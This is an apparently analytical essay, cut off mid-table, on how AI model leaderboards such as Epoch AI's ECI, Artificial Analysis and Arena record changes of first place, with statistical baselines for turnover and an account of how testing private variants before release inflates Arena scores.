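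Neither gap was large. For models whose ability is near the difficulty of ARC-AGI, the July gap of 0.29 points corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points on that test, and the September gap of 0.77 points corresponds to about 4. On WeirdML, the differences would be less than half as big.

Epoch AI notes that refits rarely change the rankings much. That may well be true of the list as a whole, but the top two models can be so close that even a small revision swaps them.

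### Which versions of a model can compete

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much work they do before answering. Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately, and first place usually goes to a model at its highest setting. The ranking does not account for cost. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a ranking by value for money would have put Astra clearly ahead.

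The ECI gives each model one score for all its settings, so GPT-5.5 has 158.63 in both the low-effort and very-high-effort rows of the July table. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI uses a model's best result across settings. This makes the list simpler, but a model tested at five settings has more chances of a lucky result than a model tested at one.

Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistical method as the ECI. For that index, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows only each model's highest-scoring setting. A claim that a model is "first on Artificial Analysis" could therefore refer to either of two rankings with different rules.

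Which model ranks first can also depend on whether OpenAI's "Pro" models are included. These are more expensive versions that use extra computing power on each answer, and Epoch AI counts them as separate models. (Google also uses the word "Pro", but for its main models.) In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro was first, more than two points ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI had left out OpenAI's Pro versions, Claude Fable 5 would have been first. In the September data, Fable 5 leads with or without them.

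A composite index may also rank models that most people can't use. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in October. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points while it was unavailable, and named Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, the most intelligent available model. Both Claude models were Anthropic's, so whether the unavailable one counted affected which model led but not which provider.

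For a customer choosing a model, the leader is the best one available, but someone studying competition between companies may learn more about what a company can do from its restricted model. Even a ranking that includes restricted models leaves out any stronger models that companies haven't let outsiders test.

The ECI's published entry rule concerns test scores and doesn't mention public access. In the ECI's July table, the entry for GPT-5.5 includes some results from before the model's release. The table also lists an unreleased Google system, but without an ECI score.

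### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI at first gave Claude Opus 5.5 an ECI of 167, narrowly ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But when Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November, Epoch AI's newsletter listed the previous record as GPT-6 Astra's 169. Astra had gained about two points and overtaken Opus 5.5 after both models were on the index.

Since Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, a refit almost certainly produced the new order. A change of scale can't explain it, because stretching the scale or moving it up would change the scores but leave the models in the same order. It is less clear what changed in the refit.

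New test results may explain the revision. A model can join the index with only four usable scores, so a few more can change a recent release's score a lot. Results for other models could also have changed the estimated difficulty of the tests. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than two points across Epoch AI's tables, so a revision of this size isn't unusual.

Epoch AI also seems to have changed its statistical method. Its September analysis used 500 bootstrap samples, a form of repeated sampling that Arena once used, but it now uses the method described above. Epoch AI doesn't discuss Opus 5.5 or Astra on its methodology page, and any combination of these changes could be responsible. Running the index's public code with each method on the data from before and after the revision would show how much each change contributed.

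The revision could change the date when Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI. Astra was on the Artificial Analysis index by 4 September, and Opus 5.5 took first place there on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026). If Astra was also leading the ECI when Opus 5.5 came out, the original scores would mean that Anthropic took first place from OpenAI in September and kept it when Fable 5.2 arrived. With the revised scores, Opus 5.5 never led, and Anthropic took first place only in November. That would be about seven weeks later, which is as long as the typical lead on the ECI.

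## Counting lead changes, and how many steady progress alone would produce

Two people could count different numbers of lead changes from the same table, even if Epoch AI never revised another score. They might disagree about when a lead begins, whether a gain of a third of a point ends it, or whether a change counts when the old and new leaders came from the same company.

Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 include a release date and an ECI score for each model, so it's possible to count lead changes under different rules. Under the simplest rule, a model takes the lead if it scores higher than every model released before it. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, this gives 17 lead changes, and in 9 of them first place passed to a different provider. Each of the other rows below changes one thing about that rule.

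| Rule | Lead changes | Provider changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use release dates and count any increase | 17 | 9 |
| Check the leader only on the 1st of each month | 17 | 9 |
| Check the leader only on the 15th of each month | 16 | 7 |
| Date OpenAI's o3 from its announcement | 16 | 7 |
| Put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Count only statistically clear changes | 6 | 2 |

### Models or providers

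OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it. The newer model led for another 98 days before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. These are two separate leads when counted by model, but a single lead of 194 days when counted by provider.

OpenAI had an even longer run in 2025:

| Model | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
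| o3 | 16 April | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 42 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended OpenAI's run on 18 November, after 216 days. The lead changed three times during the run, but no other company held it. xAI came close with Grok 4, released on 9 July, which scores 146.91 to o3-pro's 147.51. With another 0.7 points, Grok 4 would have led for 29 days and split OpenAI's run into leads of 84 and 103 days.

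Over the whole period after GPT-4, the median completed lead is 48 days for models and 78 days for providers. Although first place changed often, OpenAI held it for about 80% of the time between the releases of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### When a lead begins

A model can have several plausible starting dates. Epoch AI's July 2026 table lists an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025 and a preview version from 31 March. Google's lead lasted 22 days counting from the first date, or 16 counting from the second.

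Announcements can come months before releases. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. The released version scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If o3 had counted from its announcement, and had already been as good as the released version, Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led. OpenAI would have held first place for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025.

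The third option is the date when a model appears on the leaderboard. ProPakistani quotes a post dated 16 June, a week after Claude Fable 5 came out, about the model taking first place on the ECI. If every model appeared a week late, the lead lengths would stay the same, but uneven delays can change them. For example, if Gemini 2.5 Pro had appeared more than three weeks late and o3 on time, a record based on listing dates would not show Google's lead.

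Even when release dates are exact, a daily count can miss a lead change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026. In the July table, both score higher than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.3 Codex is 0.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6. A daily count therefore goes straight from one OpenAI model to another. If Opus 4.6 came out first that day, an hourly count would show Anthropic taking the lead and losing it within hours, adding one lead change and two provider changes.

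Monthly snapshots miss more. Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November to 11 December 2025, so someone who checked the table on the 15th of each month would have seen OpenAI in first place in both November and December. Checking on the 20th would have caught that lead but missed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The two shortest leads in the data, which are the easiest to miss, are both Google's.

### Averaging the leads

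GPT-4 led for 352 days, which raises the mean completed lead from 52 days to 70. It raises the median only from 48 days to 49, so the median better describes a typical lead. The mean is still useful for calculating turnover, since a mean lead of 52 days is equivalent to seven lead changes a year.

The current leader's unfinished lead also makes the average length of a lead hard to estimate. Claude Fable 5 had been in first place for 84 days when Epoch AI collected the September data. Leaving out unfinished leads makes the average too short, because a long lead is more likely than a short one to be under way when the data end. Counting this lead as 84 days also makes the average too short.

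A standard way to estimate the average length of a lead is to divide all the days observed, including those in the unfinished lead, by the number of leads that ended. Since the release of Claude 3 Opus, that is 915 days divided by 16, or about 57 days. Leaving out Fable 5 gives 52 days, and counting its lead as finished gives 54.

### How large a gain should count

Epoch AI counts any gain, however small. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.29 points higher than Claude Fable 5, so by that count Fable 5 had never led. The gap was well within the margin of error, and the September scores reversed it.

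The small difference between the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro also determines how long OpenAI's run in first place lasted. The run began with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and ended after 180 days if Fable 5 is ahead, but was still going on 1 September, after 264 days, if GPT-5.5 Pro is. Even with the September scores, the chance that Fable 5 is the more capable model is only about 60%, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent.

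Epoch AI can now directly calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change of method that made this possible. In November, Epoch AI put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. A count of lead changes could recognise a new leader only when this probability is above some threshold, such as 90%. Astra would then count as having passed Fable 5.1, but whether it had passed Opus 5.5 would remain undecided.

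The September intervals allow a rough version of this test for the older models. If a new leader counts only when its entire 90% interval lies above the current leader's, GPT-4 stays in first place for 548 days, until o1-mini arrives. After that, only o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro qualify, which leaves 6 of the 17 lead changes. The lead changes provider only twice, when Google takes it with Gemini 3 Pro and when OpenAI takes it back with GPT-5.4 Pro.

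Epoch AI expected that counting only significant changes would lengthen several leads "moderately", but this test has a much bigger effect. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is strict, but a direct test of the gaps at the 90% level, like the earlier one for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, picks out the same six changes if the errors are independent. A lower threshold would count more changes.

The strict rule keeps GPT-5.4 Pro in first place until the data end in September 2026, even though six other models had higher scores by then, because none of them was far enough ahead to replace it. It would be more accurate to say there was no clear leader during that time.

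So few changes pass the test because the leading models usually improve in small steps. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In seven weeks, the length of a typical lead, progress at that rate adds:

14 × 49 / 365 ≈ 1.9 points

The actual steps are about the same size. The best score rose by 25.8 points in 12 steps from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, or about 2.2 points per step. But the margins of error for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 are about 3 points each, and the margin for the gap between them is about 4.4. At 14 points a year, the best score takes almost four months to rise that much, so a new model typically takes the lead long before the gain is large enough to show that it's better than the previous leader.

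Revisions can also be as large as a typical step. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 points, three fewer than in November, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October puts Fable 5.1 at 166.

### Lead changes without a race

First place would sometimes change even if every company ignored its rivals, so a count of lead changes means little without an estimate of how often that would happen.

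Suppose companies release r models a year and a share p of them beat every earlier model. There are then r × p lead changes a year, and the average lead in days is:

365 / (r × p)

The September data include 60 models released in 2025, seven of which took first place. That makes p about 12% and the average lead 52 days. Leaving out the small, cheap models would lower r and raise p, but r times p would still be seven.

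The formula doesn't explain why p is 12%, and p can change a lot from month to month. In July 2026, companies released Grok 4.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 in just over a week. None of them took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, but the field became much closer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5's lead had shrunk from four points to one, and that the number of labs with a model above 50 had risen from two in early June to six.

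For a baseline, p has to come from an assumption about how models improve. The simplest assumption is that every new model's score falls exactly on a steadily rising line, so every release takes first place. Three companies that each released a model every five months, on schedules fixed years in advance, would then produce about seven lead changes a year, as many as there were in 2025.

Real models' scores don't fall exactly on a line, so a better baseline has to include some luck. By the mathematics of record-breaking, if models varied in quality but never improved on average, the nth model would have a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. The first 60 models would include about 4.7 leaders, counting the first model itself, and the next 60 would add only about 0.7. Lead changes would almost stop, and they haven't, which is strong evidence that models are improving.

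If average quality rises steadily, new records keep coming at a constant long-run rate. Suppose that average rises by v points a year, and that individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of s points. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that keeps the mathematics simple, the share of releases that take first place settles at:

p = 1 − e^(−1.28v / (r × s))

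Here are the results for a few values:

| Releases a year (r) | Points gained a year (v) | Scatter in points (s) | Lead changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 40 | 14 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 14 | 1 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 28 | 2 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

The first row roughly matches the main models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI released in 2025, and gives 7.2 lead changes a year. The actual rate was 6.9 a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The baseline varies randomly by about two changes a year either way, so a year with five or nine would also be unremarkable.

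The method is too rough to expect a match this close, because the scatter and the number of serious contenders are both estimated from the same data. But the match does show that companies could have produced this many lead changes without reacting to each other.

The table also shows that doubling the number of releases hardly changes turnover, because most of the extra models don't take first place. Either doubling the pace of progress or halving the scatter, which makes the models more evenly matched, raises turnover by almost two thirds. Turnover could therefore rise because of faster progress or closer competition, even if companies aren't hurrying each other any more than before.

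Slower progress also accounts for some of the long leads in the early data. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year, and the last row of the table shows that this would halve turnover. GPT-4 also came out about 3 points above Epoch AI's trend line for that period, a gap the trend would have taken about half a year to close. That leaves roughly another half year of its lead to explain.

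A serious objection to using this baseline to rule out a race is that it takes the pace of progress as given, when a race might be the reason for that pace. If companies spent more on training because they feared falling behind, the trend would be steeper, and the baseline would include the extra progress as if it were ordinary. Lead changes could then match the baseline exactly, even during an intense race. The comparison can only test for a narrower reaction, in which companies time their releases to take first place from each other.

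### Which company leads next

A similar baseline exists for provider changes. Suppose m equally able companies are competing, and each is equally likely to make the next leading model. The chance that it comes from the current leader's company is 1/m, so the expected share of lead changes that are also provider changes is:

1 − 1/m

With three equal companies, two thirds of lead changes should move first place to a different company, or about 11 of the 17 in the September data. The actual number was 9, closer to the 8.5 expected with two companies. But the difference could easily be luck, because three equal companies would produce nine or fewer such changes about one time in six.

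The companies weren't equal, however. Of the 17 models that took first place after GPT-4, OpenAI made 12, Anthropic 3 and Google 2. If leaders came in random order but in those proportions, the chance of two in a row coming from different companies would be one minus the sum of the squared shares:

1 − (12/17)² − (3/17)² − (2/17)² ≈ 46%

This predicts about 8 provider changes, against the actual 9. Again, chance is enough to explain the count.

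Later counts depend on the same kinds of choices. Globaia, which publishes interactive charts about AI, used Epoch AI's index to count 12 provider changes between March 2023 and November 2026. The nine changes above, plus OpenAI's return to first place with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's with Claude Fable 5.2, make only 11. The twelfth could come from one close result that was reversed in a later version of the index.

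The order of the leaders gives slightly more reason to suspect a reaction. Each of the first four times Anthropic or Google took first place, an OpenAI model was next to lead. But OpenAI made most of the leading models, so this would happen by chance about one time in four.

If OpenAI was speeding up releases to regain first place, it should have overtaken rivals' leading models sooner than it replaced its own. The four rival models it overtook had led for an average of 42 days, slightly less than the 55-day average for the eight OpenAI models it replaced itself. Individual leads vary by about 24 days, so with this few cases, a 13-day difference could easily be due to chance.

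The two Google models held first place for only 22 and 23 days, and their replacements look most like a rival's response. The second lead ended with the launch of GPT-5.2, which followed Altman's code red, though the evidence that the launch was a response is mixed. Anthropic's two leads lasted 40 and 84 days, with no sign that a rival hurried to respond.

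## How often first place has changed since 2023

First place on the ECI did not change for almost a year after GPT-4 came out. Since then it has changed about six or seven times a year, and the rate has not clearly increased. The records for Arena and the Artificial Analysis index have more gaps, and they often have a different company in first place than the ECI does.

### The ECI since GPT-4

In Epoch AI's study of July 2026, which measured each lead from one release to the next, GPT-4 led for 352 days. None of the 17 models that followed it in first place through June 2026 led for 100 days or more. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

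The table extends that record to early December 2026. Scores up to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's September data. The last three come from October and November newsletters, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Model | Provider | Took first place | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
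| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
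| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | about 85 |
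| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | about 2 September 2026 | 166 | about 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 4 September 2026 | 169 | about 66 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 | unfinished or disputed |

The September 2026 dates are approximate. Arena added Fable 5.1 to its tables on 2 September and Astra on 5 September, and Artificial Analysis had tested Astra by 4 September. If the models came out in that order, Fable 5.1 led for the shortest time of any model in the record.

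Claude Opus 5.5 is missing from the table because it is unclear whether it ranked above Astra. On 23 October, Epoch AI listed the two as tied for first place at 169. If Opus 5.5 passed Astra on its release in September, Astra led for about 18 days instead of 66.

Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, the largest step since o1 in December 2024. The trend Epoch AI fitted in September predicted a top score of about 168 by Fable 5.2's release, with a 90% range that reached just under 174. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, other companies would have needed about four months to close that gap. But eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. A large lead in points therefore doesn't guarantee a long lead in days, since a rival may have a model of similar strength almost ready.

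### How solid is GPT-4's 352 days?

The length of GPT-4's lead depends on very small score differences. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.32 points, and an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch AI dates to 25 January 2024, fell 0.21 points short. Both gaps are far smaller than the 90% intervals for the three models' scores, which are between 6 and 10 points wide. GPT-4's lead would have lasted 317 days if GPT-4 Turbo had scored slightly higher, or 392 days if Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower. Either would still be more than three times as long as any lead since.

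It is less certain that GPT-4's lead was the longest ever. The public ECI does not score models from before 2023, so an older model could have led for longer. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely, based on provisional scores that it describes as highly uncertain.

The July study counted 17 later leaders and named GPT-5.5 Pro as the current one, but the September list reaches 17 only by including Claude Fable 5. The extra model in the July count may have been Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the previous leader on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. Adding or removing one lead barely changes the median.

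### Has turnover risen since 2024?

Counting the changes in the table by calendar year gives:

| Year | Lead changes | Provider changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from 14 March | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 7 | 3 |

First place began changing much more often when GPT-4's lead ended, and the rate has stayed about the same since. Counting Opus 5.5 as a leader would make eight lead changes in 2026, and counting GPT-6.2 Astra as well would make nine. Even nine could be chance variation at a steady pace of progress.

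Lead lengths are slightly better evidence that turnover is rising. Leads that began in 2024 lasted 65 days on average, compared with 45 days for those that began in 2025 and 46 for the completed ones from 2026. But individual leads vary so much in length that a 20-day difference between groups of six or seven could easily be chance. Fable 5's lead in summer 2026, one of the most recent, was also among the longest since GPT-4.

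The fastest early run of changes came before progress on the ECI sped up. In the 112 days from 29 February to 20 June 2024, first place changed four times, though the best score rose by less than 4 points. The first reasoning models, which mark the start of the faster trend, didn't arrive until that September, so faster progress can't have ended the quiet period. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 had a large head start, and once Anthropic had caught up, small improvements were enough to change the leader.

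Turnover in first place increased sharply from 2023 to 2026 but hardly at all from 2024 to 2026. Claims that AI companies are overtaking each other ever faster usually depend on using 2023 as the starting point.

### Arena's figure of 35 days

In January 2026, Smith reported on Aigazine that Arena had studied every leader since mid-2023 and found a shorter average stay in first place, about 35 days. Most leaders dropped out of the top five within five months of leading and out of the top ten within about seven. By the time of the report, o1 had fallen to 56th place and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

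Smith does not explain how Arena calculated the average, and the method seems to matter. GPT-4 was first on Arena by 25 May 2023, about 965 days before mid-January 2026. If the average lead in that time was 35 days, there were about 28 leads, twice as many as on the ECI. If GPT-4 held first place throughout the first ten months, the other leads averaged about 25 days.

There could have been that many leads. Arena has often listed several versions of a model separately, so two settings of the same model could take turns in first place. Some changes also came in quick bursts, such as the swaps of November 2024. But 35 days could also be a median, which GPT-4's long lead would hardly affect, or an average for recent leaders only. Smith's phrase "these days" fits either a recent average or one for the whole period.

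Anyone can now check. Arena has released every leaderboard it has published since May 2023 as a public dataset, with the date of each table. A recount would work like this:

1. Take all the text tables for the overall category, keeping those with and without style control apart.
2. Find the model with the highest score on each publication date.
3. Record a lead change whenever that model differs from the one on the previous date.
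4. Repeat the count with all versions of a model merged, and again with all of a provider's models merged.
5. Calculate the mean and median lead for each count, with and without GPT-4.

The dataset preserves the rankings that visitors to the site saw at the time, including changes of leader that later votes reversed. Epoch AI's study instead applies current scores to past release dates, so it leaves out close results that a revision has since reversed. Some of the gap between 35 days and seven weeks may therefore come from this difference in method, even if models really replace each other at the same rate on both rankings.

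### Arena's leaders in 2026

Arena's changelog gives the dates on which models joined the text table but not their ranks. Its mid-November scores can fill the gap, in the same way that Epoch AI uses current scores to reconstruct the past. IT之家 lists Anthropic models in fourth to eighth place that week: Opus 5.5, Fable 5, Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.7. Putting these in order of arrival, and keeping only those that beat every earlier one, produces this record:

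| Took first place | Model | Provider | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | up to 125 |
| 10 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 107 |
| 25 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 5 |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 29 to 46 |
| 29 October to mid-November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | unfinished on 22 November |

The first two rows are the least certain. Stanford HAI confirms that Anthropic was first in March, but all five Anthropic models were within 6 points of each other in November. Opus 4.7, released in April, ranked just below Opus 4.6, so by these scores it never led. But with gaps this small, Opus 4.7 may well have been at the top of the table visitors saw in May. The method also misses any leader that Arena had removed by November.

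Sources disagree about the autumn dates too. 杨 says Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September, two days after Arena added it to the text table. The difference is bigger for Carbon, which 杨 puts in first place on 29 October but IT之家 describes as new in the week of 9 to 15 November. The later date fits Carbon's vote count better. Argon had collected about 450 votes a day, and at that rate Carbon's 4,273 votes would have taken less than ten days. Carbon may have launched on 29 October, since Artificial Analysis had announced its results the day before.

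First place changed slowly in the early part of 2026. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 held it for most of the time from February to late September, with leads about three times as long as Arena's reported average. Smith had expected leads to get even shorter that year. Opus 4.6 also stayed in the top ten longer than the usual seven months. According to IT之家, it was still eighth on 22 November, more than nine months after its release.

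When leads are counted by provider, Anthropic seems to have led for nearly eight months. OpenAI was first on the ECI until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so different companies led the two rankings for about four months.

Arena's top score rose only 6 points during Anthropic's run, from 1503 in March to 1509 in late September, when Opus 5.5 reached first place. With a 6-point gap between two models, the stronger one would win 50.9% of votes. The average score of the top five had risen much faster over the longer term, from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by early 2026, according to Arena. That is roughly 170 points a year, though changes in Arena's method may account for part of the rise. Argon then entered at 1525, a bigger gain in a few days than Anthropic's models had made in half a year, but its score had fallen to 1520 by late November.

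The ECI shows steady progress over the same months. In the September data, Opus 4.6 scores 155 and Fable 5 scores 162, and Opus 5.5 scored 169 in October. Even allowing for revisions, that's about a year's progress at the usual rate, yet Arena's voters can barely tell these models apart. One possible reason for the difference is that any leading model can now answer most Arena questions well. Another is that providers have tuned their models to the kinds of tests the ECI includes.

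### Leaders on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis's announcements and scores give this sequence for the second half of 2026:

| Took first place | Model | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| By 4 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
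| November | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic or OpenAI |

First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed at least five times in less than six months, compared with three times on the ECI and three on Arena after Fable 5 took first place there. Artificial Analysis replaced tests in the index several times during the period, and one of those changes left Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra, so some of the extra turnover may be due to the new tests. The sequence is too short to show whether turnover on this index has risen since 2024.

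Provider changes were rarer. Anthropic held or shared first place from June until 28 October, even though its own leading model changed three times.

Google ended that run without the best model for every kind of work. Artificial Analysis put Carbon first overall with 59 points, and first on four of the nine tests: scientific tasks, factual questions, hard exam questions and office workflows. Those four tests make up 45% of the index by November's weights. Carbon was not first in coding, and it was behind models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects.

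### When the three rankings disagree

Combining the three records shows how much the answer to "who is ahead?" depends on the ranking:

| Date in 2026 | ECI | Artificial Analysis | Arena text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 August | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 October | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
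| 1 November | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon |
| 22 November | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |

In July Anthropic led all three rankings, at least by the scores used here. OpenAI took first place on the ECI in early September and Google took it on Arena on 30 September, so by 1 October each ranking had a different leader. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index until 28 October, when Google overtook it.

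In November the disagreement was not just about close results at the top. These are four of the strongest models, with their ECI scores from October and November and their Arena results from November:

| Model | ECI | Arena text score | Arena text rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 1503 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 1507 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 1485 or lower | 23 or lower |
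| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 1520 | 2 |

Argon has the lowest ECI score of the four but the highest Arena score. On the ECI, it is 8 points behind Fable 5.2, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. On Arena, voters would be expected to prefer Argon's answers to Fable 5.2's about 52% of the time. In mid-November, IT之家 listed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in 20th place, above every OpenAI model, while in Epoch AI's September data Kimi K3 was well behind OpenAI's best model.

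A model's rank depends more on the kind of work tested than on whether Arena runs the ranking. Arena's agent ranking, which started in June, uses signals from real tasks, such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again. According to 杨, Fable 5.2 was first in that ranking, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh. This order is closer to the ECI's than to that of Arena's text ranking. A company that concentrates on agents may therefore gain little on the text ranking, even if its models are improving quickly.

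The two leaderboards also disagree about three models from a single company, Anthropic. On the ECI, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 score slightly higher with each version, at 155.0, 155.9 and 157.7, though the intervals for neighboring versions overlap. Arena's mid-November text table had them in the opposite order, at sixth, eighth and 27th. Opus 4.8 was about 20 points behind Opus 4.6 there, a gap too large to dismiss as noise. Someone following Arena would have concluded that Anthropic was falling behind while the ECI showed it improving.

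The leader on a single index can differ by skill. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI in September, Lee also calculated separate scores for maths and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. OpenAI would not have taken the lead from Anthropic on a ranking based only on software engineering.

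## Private testing of model variants before release

On Arena, a provider can test several private variants of a model before release and publish only the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants tested. It raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly luck. A model can therefore take first place when it would have missed it with a single test.

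### How a private test works

LMSYS (2024) published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. A test has four steps:

1. The provider gives Arena access to an unreleased model, and Arena adds it to battles under an alias.
2. Visitors vote on its answers without learning whose model it is.
3. Once the score is stable, Arena shares it privately with the provider. The provider can also withdraw the model before then.
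4. The provider decides what to release. Arena ranks only publicly available models, so the scores of the other variants stay private.

In August 2024, OpenAI tested a version of ChatGPT-4o for a week as "anonymous-chatbot" and collected more than 11,000 votes. The model then took first place with a 17-point lead, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). A year later, a Google image model spent two weeks on Arena under an alias and became the most-voted model in the site's history, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026).

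Private tests are common. About two years after the site opened, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 of them and more than 400 public models. Companies have an ordinary reason to run private tests, since training often ends with several candidates that differ slightly in their data or settings, and the company has to choose one.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

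Suppose a provider tests two identical copies of a model. Each measured score equals the true score plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, and the gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, on average, so the higher score is too high by about 0.56s on average.

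The same reasoning works for more copies. Let F(x) be the chance that one copy scores below x. The chance that all N copies score below x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, which is smaller, so the best score tends to be higher than a single score. The average gain is the area between the two curves:

average gain = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

For a bell curve, this equals the standard deviation times a multiplier c(N). The last column assumes a standard error of 5 points, which is realistic for a model with a few thousand votes.

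| Variants tested (N) | c(N) | Average gain if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points |

Most of the gain from testing variants comes from the first ten or so, but even a small gain matters when two companies have equally good models. If one company tests ten copies of its model and the other tests one, each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the first company has a ten in eleven chance of scoring higher.

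Real variants aren't identical, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of d, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(d² + s²), and the average gain is c(N) times that. A share d²/(d² + s²) of the gain is real and the rest is luck. For 27 variants and a standard error of 5 points, this gives:

| Spread of true scores (d) | Total gain | Real | Luck |
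|---|---|---|---|
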